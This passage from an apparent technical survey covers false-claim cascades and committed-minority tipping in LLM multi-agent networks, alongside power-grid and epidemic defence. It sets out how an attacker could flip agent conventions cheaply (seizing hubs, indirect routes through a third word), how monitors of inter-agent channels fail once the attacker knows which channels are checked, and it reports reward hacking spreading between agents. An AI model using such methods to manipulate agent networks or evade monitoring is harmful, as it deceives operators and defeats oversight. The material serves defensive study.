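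A false notice given to the supervisor spread to every agent in both hub-based frameworks. When it began with a worker, the average infection rate was only 10% in one framework and 16% in the other. The supervisor was therefore a trigger set by itself, which a single worker usually wasn't. False claims worded to look like a normal part of the work also reached the final output much more often than bare claims.

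#### Slowing the spread

Xie and colleagues also tested a filter on the messages between agents. It splits each message into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends the message back for rewriting if any claim contradicts a confirmed one. Depending on the mode, it also checks some or all of the claims it can't yet judge. The false claim stayed out of the final output in 89% of runs in the mode that used the fewest tokens and 94% in the strictest mode, which used about 2.7 times as many tokens per safe result. The rate was 32% when agents only reviewed their own work, and 3% with detection but no blocking.

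The filter worked by slowing transmission. In one hub-based system, the fitted β fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in the lightest mode and 0.04 in the strictest, and the share of agents reached fell from 80% to 18% and 4%, respectively. The fitted δ was zero in both modes, so βρ still exceeded δ and the claim would in theory have kept spreading. A slow cascade may be harmless if the task ends first, but it has time to spread in an agent network that runs for weeks.

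### Whether extra links make cascades larger

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) derive a similar condition in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* and show that it depends on how agents divide their messages. Suppose an agent that receives a false claim adopts it with probability q, and each link carries the claim τ times on average before the sender is corrected. Each error then causes about qτρ new ones at first, so adding links makes growth more likely. If every sender instead has a fixed budget of b messages to divide among its contacts, each error causes qb new ones regardless of the network's structure.

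Their simulations of 32 agents showed roughly this pattern. With a fixed rate per link and q = 2/3, raising the number of contacts from 16 to 30 increased the chance of an outbreak from 27% to 58%. With a fixed budget per sender, the chance still varied with the number of contacts, but only between 16% and 28%.

They also ran a test with six instances of grok-4.3 on 36 invented questions, starting each time with one agent that held a false answer. The average number of immediate neighbours that accepted it rose from 0.67 with two contacts per agent to 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. This was one third of the immediate neighbours in every layout, as expected if each link has the same probability of passing on the answer.

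That match is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the experiment's design determined the result in advance. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability, and the false report had a stated reliability of 80%. The language model always followed the more reliable source. Two of the six private sources were below 80%, so one third of the agents were bound to accept the false report. The outcome depended on fixed differences between agents rather than on chance at each link. Niu and colleagues describe the test as a check of instruction-following.

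### Links and actual influence

A map of who can read whom may also be a poor guide to who influences whom, since an agent can't attend equally to everything in a long context. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, separate the two. They score each source j for reader i by how much i sees of j, multiplied by j's standing in the network. If s(i,j) is that score and w is the width of attention, the influence of j on i is

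C(i,j) = s(i,j)^(1/w) / Σ s(i,l)^(1/w),

where the sum runs over all of i's sources l. If one source scores twice as high as another, it has twice the influence at w = 1, about ten times at w = 0.3, and only 1.26 times at w = 3.

With narrow attention and one dominant source, the group's collective estimate is provably no better than an average of eight independent opinions, however many agents there are. With wide attention, the group can use everyone's information equally, but only if links run both ways and every agent has the same number of links.

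In one test by Liu and colleagues, each of 24 agents held a different clue to a puzzle, and a confident agent with the wrong answer sat at the hub. Widening attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points. In a 16-agent game of finding a hidden adversary, the gain was 61 points. Liu and colleagues set the width of attention by showing each agent only the sources that made up 90% of its calculated influence. The experiments therefore show the effect of narrow attention, but they don't measure how narrow a model's attention is when it can read every message. The results also suggest that changing which messages agents see could change which seeds are dangerous, even when the links stay the same.

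### Cascades that do not correct themselves

Classical models mostly assume that an active node stays active, but people often correct a bad start. In the well-known Music Lab experiment of 2006, for example, participants chose among 48 unknown songs while seeing how often others had downloaded them. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 13 language models and 168,480 agents in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*.

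Each agent saw 48 song titles, chose four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one group of 1,440 agents saw no information about others' choices. Sixteen separate groups of 720 saw how many recommendations each song had so far, and in half of these groups the most recommended songs also came first in the list.

For every model, agents that saw the counts made different choices from agents that chose independently. On average, the distribution of recommendations shifted about nine times as much as it did for humans with counts alone, and about four times as much with ordered lists. With ordered lists, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did, for all 13 models.

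In 15 of 16 human groups, choices moved closer to independent preferences in the second half of the experiment. The language-model groups showed no consistent movement in either direction. In this respect, irreversible cascade models may suit language-model agents better than they suit people. But the human participants listened to the music and downloaded it, while the agents read lyrics, so the task may partly explain the difference. The agents' choices might also have moved closer to independent preferences in longer runs.

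Models with higher scores on a general capability index herded less. With ordered lists, GPT-5 was close to the human level, while the small Gemma 3 4B moved more than eight times as far. Baumann and Starnini used a similarly small model, so the tipping points they found probably don't apply to much stronger models.

### Persuasion, relays and memory

In a standard cascade model, an activated node spreads the cascade just as a seed does. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) suggests that persuaded agents are much weaker sources than the original persuader. The study covered 4,400 runs with four models, 55 policy statements and five networks taken from Twitter, each with 18 to 42 agents. Over ten rounds, one agent argued for a statement or two argued for opposite sides. After each round, the researchers estimated every other agent's position from the probabilities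 it gave to seven possible answers.

With two opposing persuaders, each message an agent saw directly from one of them was associated with a small shift towards that persuader's side. Over a whole run, the shifts added up to between 0.16 and 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Messages relayed by other agents mostly had much weaker associations, although for Gemini 2.5 Pro a relayed message from the second persuader's side had about as strong an association as a direct one. With a single persuader, the associations were close to zero and inconsistent. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the messages caused the shifts.

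Density had opposite effects depending on whether the agents faced one persuader or two opposing ones. With one persuader, 22–52% of agents in the densest network moved towards it, compared with 69–83% in the sparser networks. When a second persuader argued against the first, 49–68% moved towards the first in the densest network, compared with 37–55% in the others. No classical model with a single spreading state would predict this reversal. But only one of the five networks was dense, and the agents' starting opinions depended on their positions in it, so density may not be the cause.

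Agents in this experiment also carried their current position into the next round, which Baumann and Starnini's agents could not do. This memory undermines the formula for F, because an agent that has declined twice may be more or less likely to decline a third time. The order in which contacts share could then affect which agents end up active, so the same seeds might start a cascade in one order but not another.

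Changes of position were also hard to see in what agents wrote. Only 0.18% of messages stated a reversal and 12.4% a softening of view. A search that checks only the messages for a collapse could therefore class a set of seeds as harmless while most agents in the network are changing position.

### Agents that make the same mistakes

Most cascade models assume that agents respond independently of one another, given their neighbours' states. This assumption is hard to defend when many agents run on the same model. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports an experiment in which three copies of a model judged the same teammate. All three were wrong together more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, by a factor of 4.7 to 18.6 for Claude models and 3.5 for GPT-5.4-mini. Most of this excess arose because some cases were harder than others for every observer, so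 mixing different models removes only part of the problem.

Models from different developers also make correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlations between models that were more accurate or came from the same developer. More capable agents may therefore be less prone to herding but make more similar mistakes independently.

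Adding links is a weaker safeguard when agents share errors. Niu and colleagues calculate that if agents are each right 65% of the time and make mistakes independently, an agent that takes a majority vote with its contacts needs 16 contacts to reach 90% accuracy. If the contacts tend to be wrong on the same questions, the agent needs more of them, or cannot reach 90% with any number, and every added link can still carry false claims.

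They can also turn a harmless seed into a trigger set. Suppose a hub passes a false claim to ten agents, each of which accepts it with probability 10%, and a cascade counts as system-wide if at least five accept. If the agents respond independently, the chance of a system-wide cascade is about 0.16%. If all ten run on the same model and always accept or reject a claim together, the chance is 10%, although the average number of acceptances is one in both cases. Real agents probably fall between these extremes. Running one claim 200 times gives a precise collapse rate for that claim but little information about other claims, so a tester with a fixed number of runs should spread them over many claims.

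## Measured critical minorities in populations of language-model agents

An attacker may want to overturn an existing agreement among agents, such as a file format, a price or the name of a product. Researchers measure how hard this is with a committed minority, a set of agents that always promote one option. The critical fraction is the smallest share of committed agents that tips the population to their option, under a stated rule for placing them. Unlike the nodes in most cascade models, the other agents can switch back at any time, so the committed agents have to keep promoting it.

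### The naming game

These measurements come from the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a word from a short list without seeing the other's choice. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), both agents gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt lists its most recent games, usually the last five, with both players' choices and its own score. Agents aren't told that a wider population exists.

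The agents come to agree on a word across the group, although the rules don't reward them for it. In populations of 24 agents with ten possible words, three of the four models tested settled on a single word by round 15, where a round has as many games as there are agents. The fourth model, Llama 2, took longer.

### Tipping a small group

To measure the critical fraction, Flint Ashery and colleagues used only two words, the letters Q and M. Every agent began with a memory of successful games played with the same letter. The researchers then added committed agents that always played the other letter, and looked for the smallest number needed to convert the whole group. For most models, the group had 30 rounds to convert.

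The table calls M the strong word, because populations that started with no convention settled on it more often than on Q.

| Model | Agents | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

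For comparison, Flint Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment with people that found a critical fraction of 25%, and theoretical models that put it between 10% and 40%. The range for language models is much wider. Its lower end, 2%, is one agent out of 48, the smallest minority possible, and comes from three runs with agents that remembered only three games. This shows that a single committed agent can be enough, but not that 2% would be enough in a group of thousands.

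In these groups any agent can meet any other and all of them run on the same model, so every set of five committed agents is equivalent to any other set of five. The numbers in the table are therefore direct estimates of the size of the minimum trigger set within the time allowed. Llama 3.1 agents that had agreed on Q switched to M with no committed agents, so their minimum trigger set was empty.

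The responses of Llama 3.1 agents show how one letter can be so much stronger than the other. Agents with no memory chose the two about equally often, so testing single agents with no history would have missed the bias. But agents that had failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, picked M next 85% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, they picked Q only 45% of the time, whereas unbiased agents would have picked it 85% of the time. Asymmetries like this add up over many games, and all 40 populations that started without a convention ended on M.

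### Placing committed agents on a network

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) measured critical fractions on networks of 10,000 agents, far too many to run a language model for every move. It used a shortcut from *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five games can have only 1,365 different memories. Flint, Aiello and colleagues gave the model each memory and recorded the probability that it would choose each word. Simulations can then look up these probabilities instead of calling the model, and their results closely matched those of runs that did call it.

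Passaro and colleagues used these stored responses for four models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) and eleven pairs of words, such as "tall" and "short". They tested each pair in both directions, which gives 88 combinations. For each combination, the procedure was as follows:

1. Start with every agent agreeing on one word, with a full memory of successful games.
2. Replace a fraction p of the agents with committed agents that always play the other word. Choose those with the most links, those with the fewest, or a random set.
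3. Run the simulation 200 times and count how often the population flips.
4. Try a smaller p if at least half the runs flipped and a larger p if not, halving the remaining range each time until it is no wider than one percentage point.

The result is the smallest fraction that flips the population at least half the time. The table shows this fraction for two networks in which every agent has at least four links. In the uneven network, a few hubs have up to 100 links. An agent with ten links holds ten link ends. The last column, calculated from the distribution of links, gives the share of all link ends that a minority of the median size would hold.

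| Network | Placement | Median critical fraction | Mean | Share of link ends at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven, 8.6 links on average | Most links | 2.6% | 9.0% | about 16% |
| | Random | 16.0% | 21.1% | 16% |
| | Fewest links | 34.9% | 36.6% | about 17% |
| More even, 4.8 links on average | Most links | 6.4% | 14.5% | about 12% |
| | Random | 12.8% | 19.0% | 13% |
| | Fewest links | 15.4% | 21.3% | about 13% |

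On the uneven network, an attacker needs about 260 agents if they are hubs, 1,600 if they are placed at random, and 3,490 if they are the agents with the fewest links. No combination required a larger minority of hubs than of random agents, or a larger minority of random agents than of agents with few links.

The last column suggests that this is because agents with more links play more often. The simulation picks a random link for each game, so an agent with 100 links plays 25 times as often as one with four. On both networks, the three placements require the committed agents to play almost equally often. The match is approximate because these are medians over very different models and words.

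The hubs' advantage therefore depends on their playing more often. In a real system, a coordinator with 100 contacts may send no more messages than anyone else, in which case an attacker would probably gain less by seizing it. Niu and colleagues found a similar dependence on message budgets in their simulations of false claims.

### Conventions that fall alone and conventions that never fall

The size of the critical minority varied widely around the medians. In 15 cases, counting each network and placement separately, the population flipped with no committed agents. All 15 were Llama 3.1 populations that had started by agreeing on "her" (against "his") or "short" (against "tall"). In six of the nine other word pairs, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn Llama's weaker word.

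At the other extreme, 27 cases needed at least 95% of the agents to be committed. Most of these came from three word pairs with QwQ-32B, where the critical fraction for random placement was 99.2%. Committed agents always agree with one another, so at that level the games between them are enough to push the overall success rate above 98%, the threshold for consensus. The few remaining agents probably never switched. For one of these pairs, "young" and "old", fewer than 1% of agents had to be committed to tip the population in the opposite direction.

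A single critical fraction for a model is therefore not very meaningful, because the same 10,000 agents on the same network can be almost impossible to move from one word but very easy to move from another.

### Whether tests on mixed groups carry over to networks

Developers will often find it easiest to test agents in one group where any agent can meet any other. Passaro and colleagues compared such a population with a random network in which each agent has exactly four links, again with 10,000 agents and the committed ones placed at random. The table gives median critical fractions, excluding cases that needed no committed agents.

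| Model | Strong word, everyone linked | Strong word, four links each | Weak word, everyone linked | Weak word, four links each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The sparse network was clearly easier to tip for GPT-4o, Phi-4, and QwQ-32B's weaker words, so a test in one large group would make the system look safer than it is. The sparse network was harder to tip for Llama 3.1's stronger words, so testers have no general correction factor to apply.

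The network can change which word usually wins. In GPT-4o populations that started with no convention, "tall" won at least 99.5% of the time if any agent could interact with any other, while "short" won at least 94.5% of the time if each agent was linked to four others. Such reversals were rare, and in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network.

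#### Group size

Flint and colleagues found that larger populations of agents are more predictable. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown, and in 72%, 98% and 100% as the population grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

In a small group, a few lucky matches early on can decide the outcome. In a very large one, luck averages out, and the share x(k) of agents with memory k follows

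dx(k)/dt = −x(k) + Σ x(i) x(j) P(k | i, j),

where the sum runs over all pairs of memories i and j, and P(k | i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after playing an agent with memory j. Full agreement on either word is a state in which these shares stop changing. For most models and word pairs, agreement on the strong word was stable, while agreement on the weak word was stable in some cases and unstable in others.

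This helps explain the extreme critical fractions. If agreement on the weak word is unstable, any small disturbance grows until the population abandons it, so a handful of committed agents is enough. If agreement on either word is stable, the committed agents must push the population past the boundary between the two states, which can take a large minority.

A percentage measured on 24 agents may not hold for 10,000, because chance can help the attacker in a small group. For Llama 3.1's strong word, the critical minority was 42% with 24 agents and a median of 24% with 10,000. But the first experiment used different words and allowed only 30 rounds, compared with up to 100,000 in the second, so the drop can't be attributed to size alone. A minority that needs 1,000 rounds to win would count as too small in a test that stops after 30.

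Individual agents' responses seem to change less with group size. In a different task with 20 to 500 agents, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that the majority's influence on each agent stayed about the same or rose slightly in larger groups, while the bias towards one option tended to shrink.

#### Newer models and richer tasks

All the models with measured critical fractions here are old by the standards of late 2026, and their task, choosing between two words, was very simple. Behaviour still spreads between newer agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that in networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on a task, compared with 2% of those without one. These figures measure the rate of spread, but they don't show how many cheating agents it would take to tip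 the whole network.

Agents may also meet in groups of three or more. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites earlier work on simpler simulated agents in which the critical fraction depended on the structure of these encounters.

### Routes through a third word

With only two words, an attacker has to move the population directly from one to the other. Passaro and colleagues cite *Indirect tipping* (Flint and others, 2026) for the point that a larger set of words opens indirect routes that change how difficult an attack is.

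A hypothetical example shows how much an indirect route could reduce the number of agents an attacker needs. Suppose that moving a population directly from A to B takes 40% of the agents, but moving it from A to C takes 10% and from C to B takes 5%. An attacker with 10% of the agents can promote C until everyone has adopted it, then promote B. The same agents can carry out every step, so a route requires only as many agents as its hardest step.

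A tester who has measured the critical fraction for every pair of words in both directions can easily calculate which route needs the fewest agents. Ten words require 90 measurements. But the attacker's agents in this example do not stay committed to one word, so an experiment that only tests B against A would give a critical fraction of 40% and miss an attack that needs a quarter as many agents.

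### Why the network results are upper bounds

Ranking agents in a network by their links doesn't find the minimum trigger set. On the uneven network, about 260 hubs were enough to start a cascade, so the minimum is about 260 or less, and a different set of 150 might also work. Passaro and colleagues tried three ways of choosing agents, none of them based on where the chosen agents are in relation to one another. A population of 10,000 has more than 10^500 possible sets of 260 agents, too many to test them all.

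The close match in link ends explains only the differences between three placements that all ignore grouping. The comparison doesn't cover committed agents placed together on purpose, which can be far more effective when agents need several exposures before they change. Taking the agents with the most links would be the best possible attack if nothing mattered except how often the committed agents play, but the match doesn't show that.

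A result from Passaro and colleagues suggests that grouping could matter here too. Large Llama 3.1 populations never settled on either "young" or "old" when any two agents could meet, but always did when each agent had four fixed partners. When the simulation reshuffled the partners before every game, the populations again failed to agree. Evidently, agents with lasting neighbours can build local agreement that survives and spreads. A block of committed agents might therefore convert one neighbourhood, which would then help convert the next. The spread might also stall at the edge of the block, and finding out would require a simulation.

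How much a search would gain probably depends on the network. Passaro and colleagues' networks have random links, so they contain few tight groups for an attacker to exploit. Feige and colleagues found that careful choice brings only limited gains on random networks under a fixed threshold. Agent systems organised into teams have many tight groups, so the best set could outperform the best-connected agents by much more there.

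Stored responses make it practical to search over combinations of agents. The search could start from the hubs, swap some of them for other agents, and keep any change that lets the set shrink. The main obstacle is noise, because removing one agent out of 260 changes how often the population flips by far too little to detect in 200 runs. The search would have to add and remove agents in blocks, at least until the set was small.

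In small teams, every possible set of a given size can be tested. A fixed network of 24 agents has 2,024 possible sets of three, so testing each set 200 times takes about 400,000 short simulations. This would show whether any three agents can tip the team, which ranking agents by their number of links cannot show.

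## Choosing which nodes to protect

Hardening any one member of a minimal trigger set prevents that set from starting a cascade, so a list of these sets can be used to choose which nodes to protect. Suppose a search of a small network finds {a, b}, {a, c} and {d, e}. Hardening a and d disables all three sets. Hardening one node can't be enough, because no node is in both {a, b} and {d, e}.

### Breaking every set on the list

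The defender wants the smallest group of nodes that includes at least one member of every trigger set. Any group that does this is called a hitting set, and finding the smallest one is NP-hard. When every trigger set is a pair, the pairs can be treated as the links of a network, and the problem is again vertex cover.

The greedy method hardens the node that belongs to the most unbroken sets, then repeats until every set is broken. If there are m sets and the best plan hardens k nodes, the greedy method hardens at most about k ln m nodes, by the same argument as for greedy seed selection. The problem is equivalent to set cover, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor much better than ln m unless P = NP.

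Small trigger sets allow a better guarantee. If no set has more than s members, the defender can repeatedly pick a set with no hardened member and harden all its members. This hardens at most s times the minimum number of nodes. For the 540 dangerous pairs in the Polish grid, the limit is twice the minimum, compared with about 6.3 times for the greedy method. The greedy method may still do better in practice, because dangerous pairs tend to share a few branches. In Eppstein and Hines's version of this grid, one branch belonged to a third of the dangerous pairs.

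A hitting set can also be larger than necessary. The five-node network has the minimal trigger sets {c} and {a, b}, so a hitting set needs two nodes, but hardening c alone is enough because the failures of a and b can spread only through c. The list of trigger sets shows where cascades start but not which nodes pass them on, so a defender should also test hardening the nodes that fail in many cascades. Similarly, in the three-bank example, the cheapest rescue was to support the lender, which wasn't in the trigger set.

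Hardening the chosen nodes may not block trigger sets that the search missed. If it had missed {b, e}, for example, hardening a and d would not block that set. *Rapid Assessment, Visualization and Mitigation of Cascading Failure Risk in Power Systems* (Rezaei, Eppstein and Hines, 2015) estimated that a million runs of Random Chemistry had found all the dangerous pairs in the Polish grid but only about 57% of the dangerous triples. Hardening a branch that appears in many known triples probably blocks many unknown ones too, but the only way to check is to search again with the chosen branches hardened.

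A defender with a limited budget has to choose which sets of failures to leave unblocked. Tönges, Härtel and Braun (2025), in *Vulnerability-Based Optimal Grid Defense Strategies for Enhancing Cyber-Physical Energy System Resilience*, list between 216 and 526 damaging attacks on each test grid, each on up to four components, and rank them by lost load. They use an integer program to choose which components to protect so as to block as many attacks as possible in order, starting with the worst. Once the attacks are listed, this takes about a second on grids with up to 154 branches. In grids that draw power from a larger network, protecting one component, typically a transformer, roughly halved the worst remaining loss.

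The best single component sometimes dropped out of the best plan for a larger budget, so a defender can't just work down a ranking as money becomes available. Tönges and colleagues also combine lists from times of high and low demand, which matters because trigger sets change with the state of the grid. In the Polish model, Rezaei and colleagues found 39 dangerous pairs at 75% of normal load, 540 at 100% and 378 at 115%.

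### Planning for an attacker who adapts

The defender-attacker-defender model doesn't need a list in advance. The defender hardens a set H of at most m components. The attacker sees this and disables a set A of at most k others. The operator then makes the best response R, for example by changing which generators run. If L is the resulting loss, the problem is

min over H of [ max over A of [ min over R of L(H, A, R) ].

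The two inner parts form the contest between attacker and operator that Bienstock and Verma studied. The outer part makes the problem much harder, because each possible H leads to a different contest.

Column-and-constraint generation solves it by adding attacks one at a time:

1. Find the best plan H against the attacks listed so far. At the start there are none.
2. Find the worst attack on that plan.
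3. If it does no more damage than step 1 predicted, stop. Otherwise, add it to the list and return to step 1.

Step 1 gives a lower limit on the loss the defender must accept, because it leaves out most attacks. Step 2 gives an upper limit, because it measures the worst loss an attack can cause under an actual plan. When the two limits are equal, the plan is optimal. The method's name comes from step 3, where each new attack adds variables (columns) for the operator's response and constraints that describe it.

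With the three trigger sets above, step 2 might first return {a, b}, so the defender hardens a. Step 2 then returns {d, e}, and the defender hardens d. No successful attack remains, and the defender never had to list {a, c}. The same loop works with a black-box simulator, but step 2 can then miss attacks, so the final plan is safe only against attacks the search can find.

*Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) applied the model to a test grid with 48 nodes and 69 lines, where the defender could protect eight lines and the attacker could disable four. It valued unmet demand at $1,000 per megawatt-hour.

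| Defence | Cost of the worst attack, per hour |
|---|---|
| None | $915,023 |
| Protect all four lines in the worst attack, then the best four others | $538,192 |
| Optimal plan | $421,028 |

The optimal plan protected only two of the four lines in the original worst attack. Protecting all four raised the cost by almost 28%, because other attacks were nearly as bad and the defender had fewer protections left to use against them.

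At the time, Brown and colleagues could not solve the full model for large grids. *Optimal power grid protection through a defender–attacker–defender model* (Yuan, Zhao and Zeng, 2014) used column-and-constraint generation to find optimal protection plans for a standard test grid much faster than the existing exact method.

In a more recent test, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose which power lines to harden against a typhoon that also cuts the communication cables carried on the lines (*Transmission Hardening Planning Against Extreme Weather Events Considering Cyber-Physical Interdependence*). On a 118-node grid, with three lines to harden and up to six damaged, the method finished in 15 rounds and under 13 minutes. However, the simulated typhoon threatened only 13 lines, which leaves 286 ways to choose the three, so the problem is much smaller than the grid's size suggests.

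Step 2 is usually the bottleneck, and it gets harder when the network's data are uncertain. Rezaei and Wei (2026), in *Robust Network Enhancement*, simplify this step by letting each uncertain quantity vary independently within its own range. The plans are still safe, and Rezaei and Wei prove a limit on how much more cautious this makes them. Their experiments cover networks that must stay connected as a tree and do not test cascades.

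### How much the attacker knows

Brown and colleagues assume the attacker has a perfect model of the system. They argue this is prudent because a less informed attacker can do no more damage than the plan allows for. Their teams of military students also found that public sources often contained everything needed to plan a devastating attack.

The assumption leaves out the benefit of secrecy, though. In a border-patrol example, Brown and colleagues estimated an 11% chance of detecting an intruder who could see all the sensors and patrols in their best visible plan. One hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks raised the chance to 60%, although they expected intruders to eventually learn about them. They consider the absolute figures questionable but the comparison plausible.

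What the attacker knows matters most when there are many routes to the target. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) studies a computer system with 33 points on its attack map and no single bottleneck. In one test, the optimal defence held the attacker's chance of success to 9%. Covering the shortest route left it at 27.5%, because the attacker switched to a parallel route. *Electric power system security* (2025) takes an intermediate approach for grids, with several possible attackers who can each choose only from the attacks within their abilities.

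Many failures are not caused by an attacker. Planning for the worst case can then use the whole budget to guard against a combination of failures that will almost never occur, leaving nothing for more likely ones. The alternative is to minimize the average loss, weighting each set of failures by its probability.

Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches on a 30-node grid. Planning for the average of 200 simulated storms led them to harden nothing, while planning for the worst case led them to harden three lines. Generators lost communication and shut down in 13 of 200 test storms under the first plan and in none under the second. They conclude that worst-case planning is more robust. But the first plan was meant to minimize average cost, and hardening nothing may well do that if the cost figures are right. A defender who finds that result unacceptable probably thinks a large blackout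 is worse than its cost in the model, and could raise that cost instead of planning as if an intelligent enemy controlled the typhoon.

### Relieving the lines behind many trigger sets

Rezaei and colleagues tested a defence against random failures that doesn't require hardening anything. They first used the trigger sets from Random Chemistry to measure how much the risk depends on each branch. If branch i fails with probability p(i), its sensitivity is

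Σ P(T) S(T) / p(i),

where the sum runs over the trigger sets T that contain i, P(T) is the probability of T and S(T) is the size of the blackout it causes. A branch scores highly if it belongs to many trigger sets, or to a few whose other members fail often or that cause very large blackouts. How much power a branch carried was a poor guide to its score, except for the most heavily loaded branches.

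They then rescheduled the generators as if the three most sensitive branches had half their real capacity, so that these branches carried less power and losing one mattered less. With the real limits restored, the risk of large blackouts was 61% lower, and the risk of blackouts that cut off at least 40% of load was 83% lower. The number of dangerous pairs fell from 540 to 320.

The change cost $33,300 an hour, which the paper gives as 1.6% of generation costs in one passage and 1.9% in another. It cut the average loss from large blackouts by 61%, but that loss was only about 50 kilowatts to begin with. The change therefore cost about $1,100 an hour for each kilowatt of loss avoided, which would be hard to justify all year round. The case is stronger during a storm, when lines are more likely to fail and to fail together. The calculation doesn't include either effect.

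### Protection from a map of the links

Health agencies rarely have a list of trigger sets, so they use what they know about contacts to choose whom to immunize. Three well-known strategies for doing this need very different amounts of information.

Protecting the hubs requires knowing how many links each node has. It works well when a single exposure can be enough to make a node fail, because hubs catch and pass on more failures than other nodes.

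In 2003, Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham proposed a strategy that doesn't require a map of the network. The agency picks people at random, asks each to name a random contact, and immunizes the contact. People with many links are more likely to be named. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people are hubs with 100 links each, and the rest have three links each. A random person has a 1% chance of being a hub. But the hubs hold 1,000 of the 3,970 link ends, so a random contact has about a 25% chance of being one if the links are random.

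NetShield, which Tong and colleagues introduced in 2010, needs the full map. It looks for the k nodes whose removal most lowers the spectral radius ρ, which determines whether a simple contagion grows at first. Computing the exact drop for every set would take too long, so NetShield scores a set S by

Σ 2ρ u(i)² − Σ A(i,j) u(i) u(j).

Here u(i) is node i's entry in the eigenvector for ρ, scaled so that the squares of its entries add up to 1, and A(i,j) is 1 if i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. The first sum runs over the nodes in S and the second over all ordered pairs of them. The second sum lowers the score of sets whose members are neighbours, since their effects overlap. Because the score is submodular, a greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score, though this guarantee doesn't apply to the drop itself.

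For a hub with four workers, ρ is 2. The hub scores 2, and removing it lowers ρ by 2, to zero. Each worker scores 0.5, but removing one lowers ρ by only 0.27.

The spectral radius, ρ, isn't always a reliable guide to cascade size. In the example with two groups of 50 and a bridge between them, removing the bridge hardly changes ρ, because each group can sustain a contagion by itself. But removing it stops a contagion that starts in one group from reaching the other.

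These strategies all ignore loads, capacities and thresholds, so they are a poor guide to protecting a grid or a bank network. Brown and colleagues warn that measures such as the number of links lead to sensible defences only if the system is very simple or the attacker relies on the same measure.

### Monitoring channels between language-model agents

Operators of language-model agents can check the messages between them, but every check takes time and sometimes blocks a harmless message. Li, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, rank the channels between agents to decide where checks are most useful. The ranking needs no data on past attacks. It averages eight measures with equal weight:

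- Six describe the channel's place in the network, such as how many shortest paths use it and whether there is another route.
- Two come from test runs on ordinary tasks. One is the drop in accuracy when the channel is removed, and the other is the drop when filler replaces its messages.

The main tests used a customer-service team whose agents each saw only part of the information. Li and colleagues measured how critical a channel was by replacing its messages with plausible but wrong ones and checking whether the team's decision changed. The top 10% of channels in the ranking accounted for 33.9% of the successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for random channels and 39.6% for the best possible choice. The six network measures alone reached 16.9%, so nearly all the improvement over random channels came from the test runs.

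They then placed a detector on some of the channels. It compares each message with the receiver's other evidence and replaces those it flags.

| Channels monitored | Attacks prevented | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| Top 20% in the ranking | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

The ranking gives nearly all the benefit of full monitoring. But even full monitoring missed two thirds of the attacks, so a better detector would help more than a better ranking. The teams were also small. The named layouts had between 4 and 20 channels, so 20% was often only one or two channels.

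A fixed choice of channels protects much less well if the attacker learns it. In three sparse layouts where the defender protected two channels, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time when the attacker knew only the ranking, but 58.3% when the attacker also knew which channels were protected. Choosing two of the top four at random before each run lowered the second rate to 47.8% but raised the first to 12.8%.

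More redundancy may be a stronger defence. Attacks rarely succeeded when every agent could read every other, or when all of them had the same information and could notice a false message, so the ranking adds little in such teams. It also scores channels one at a time, so it could miss a pair that is dangerous only in combination.

### Weighting trust between agents

Another defence leaves the channels open but changes how much weight agents give each other. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, base it on the Friedkin-Johnsen model from sociology. In this model, agent i's belief b(i) changes each round according to

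b(i, t+1) = γ s(i) + (1 − γ) [ α b(i, t) + (1 − α) Σ w(i,j) b(j, t) ].

Here s(i) is the agent's initial belief, γ is its attachment to that belief, α is its resistance to changing its current one, and w(i,j) is the weight it gives to neighbour j. Each agent's weights add up to 1. The model explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in the beliefs that six language models reported over ten rounds of discussion.

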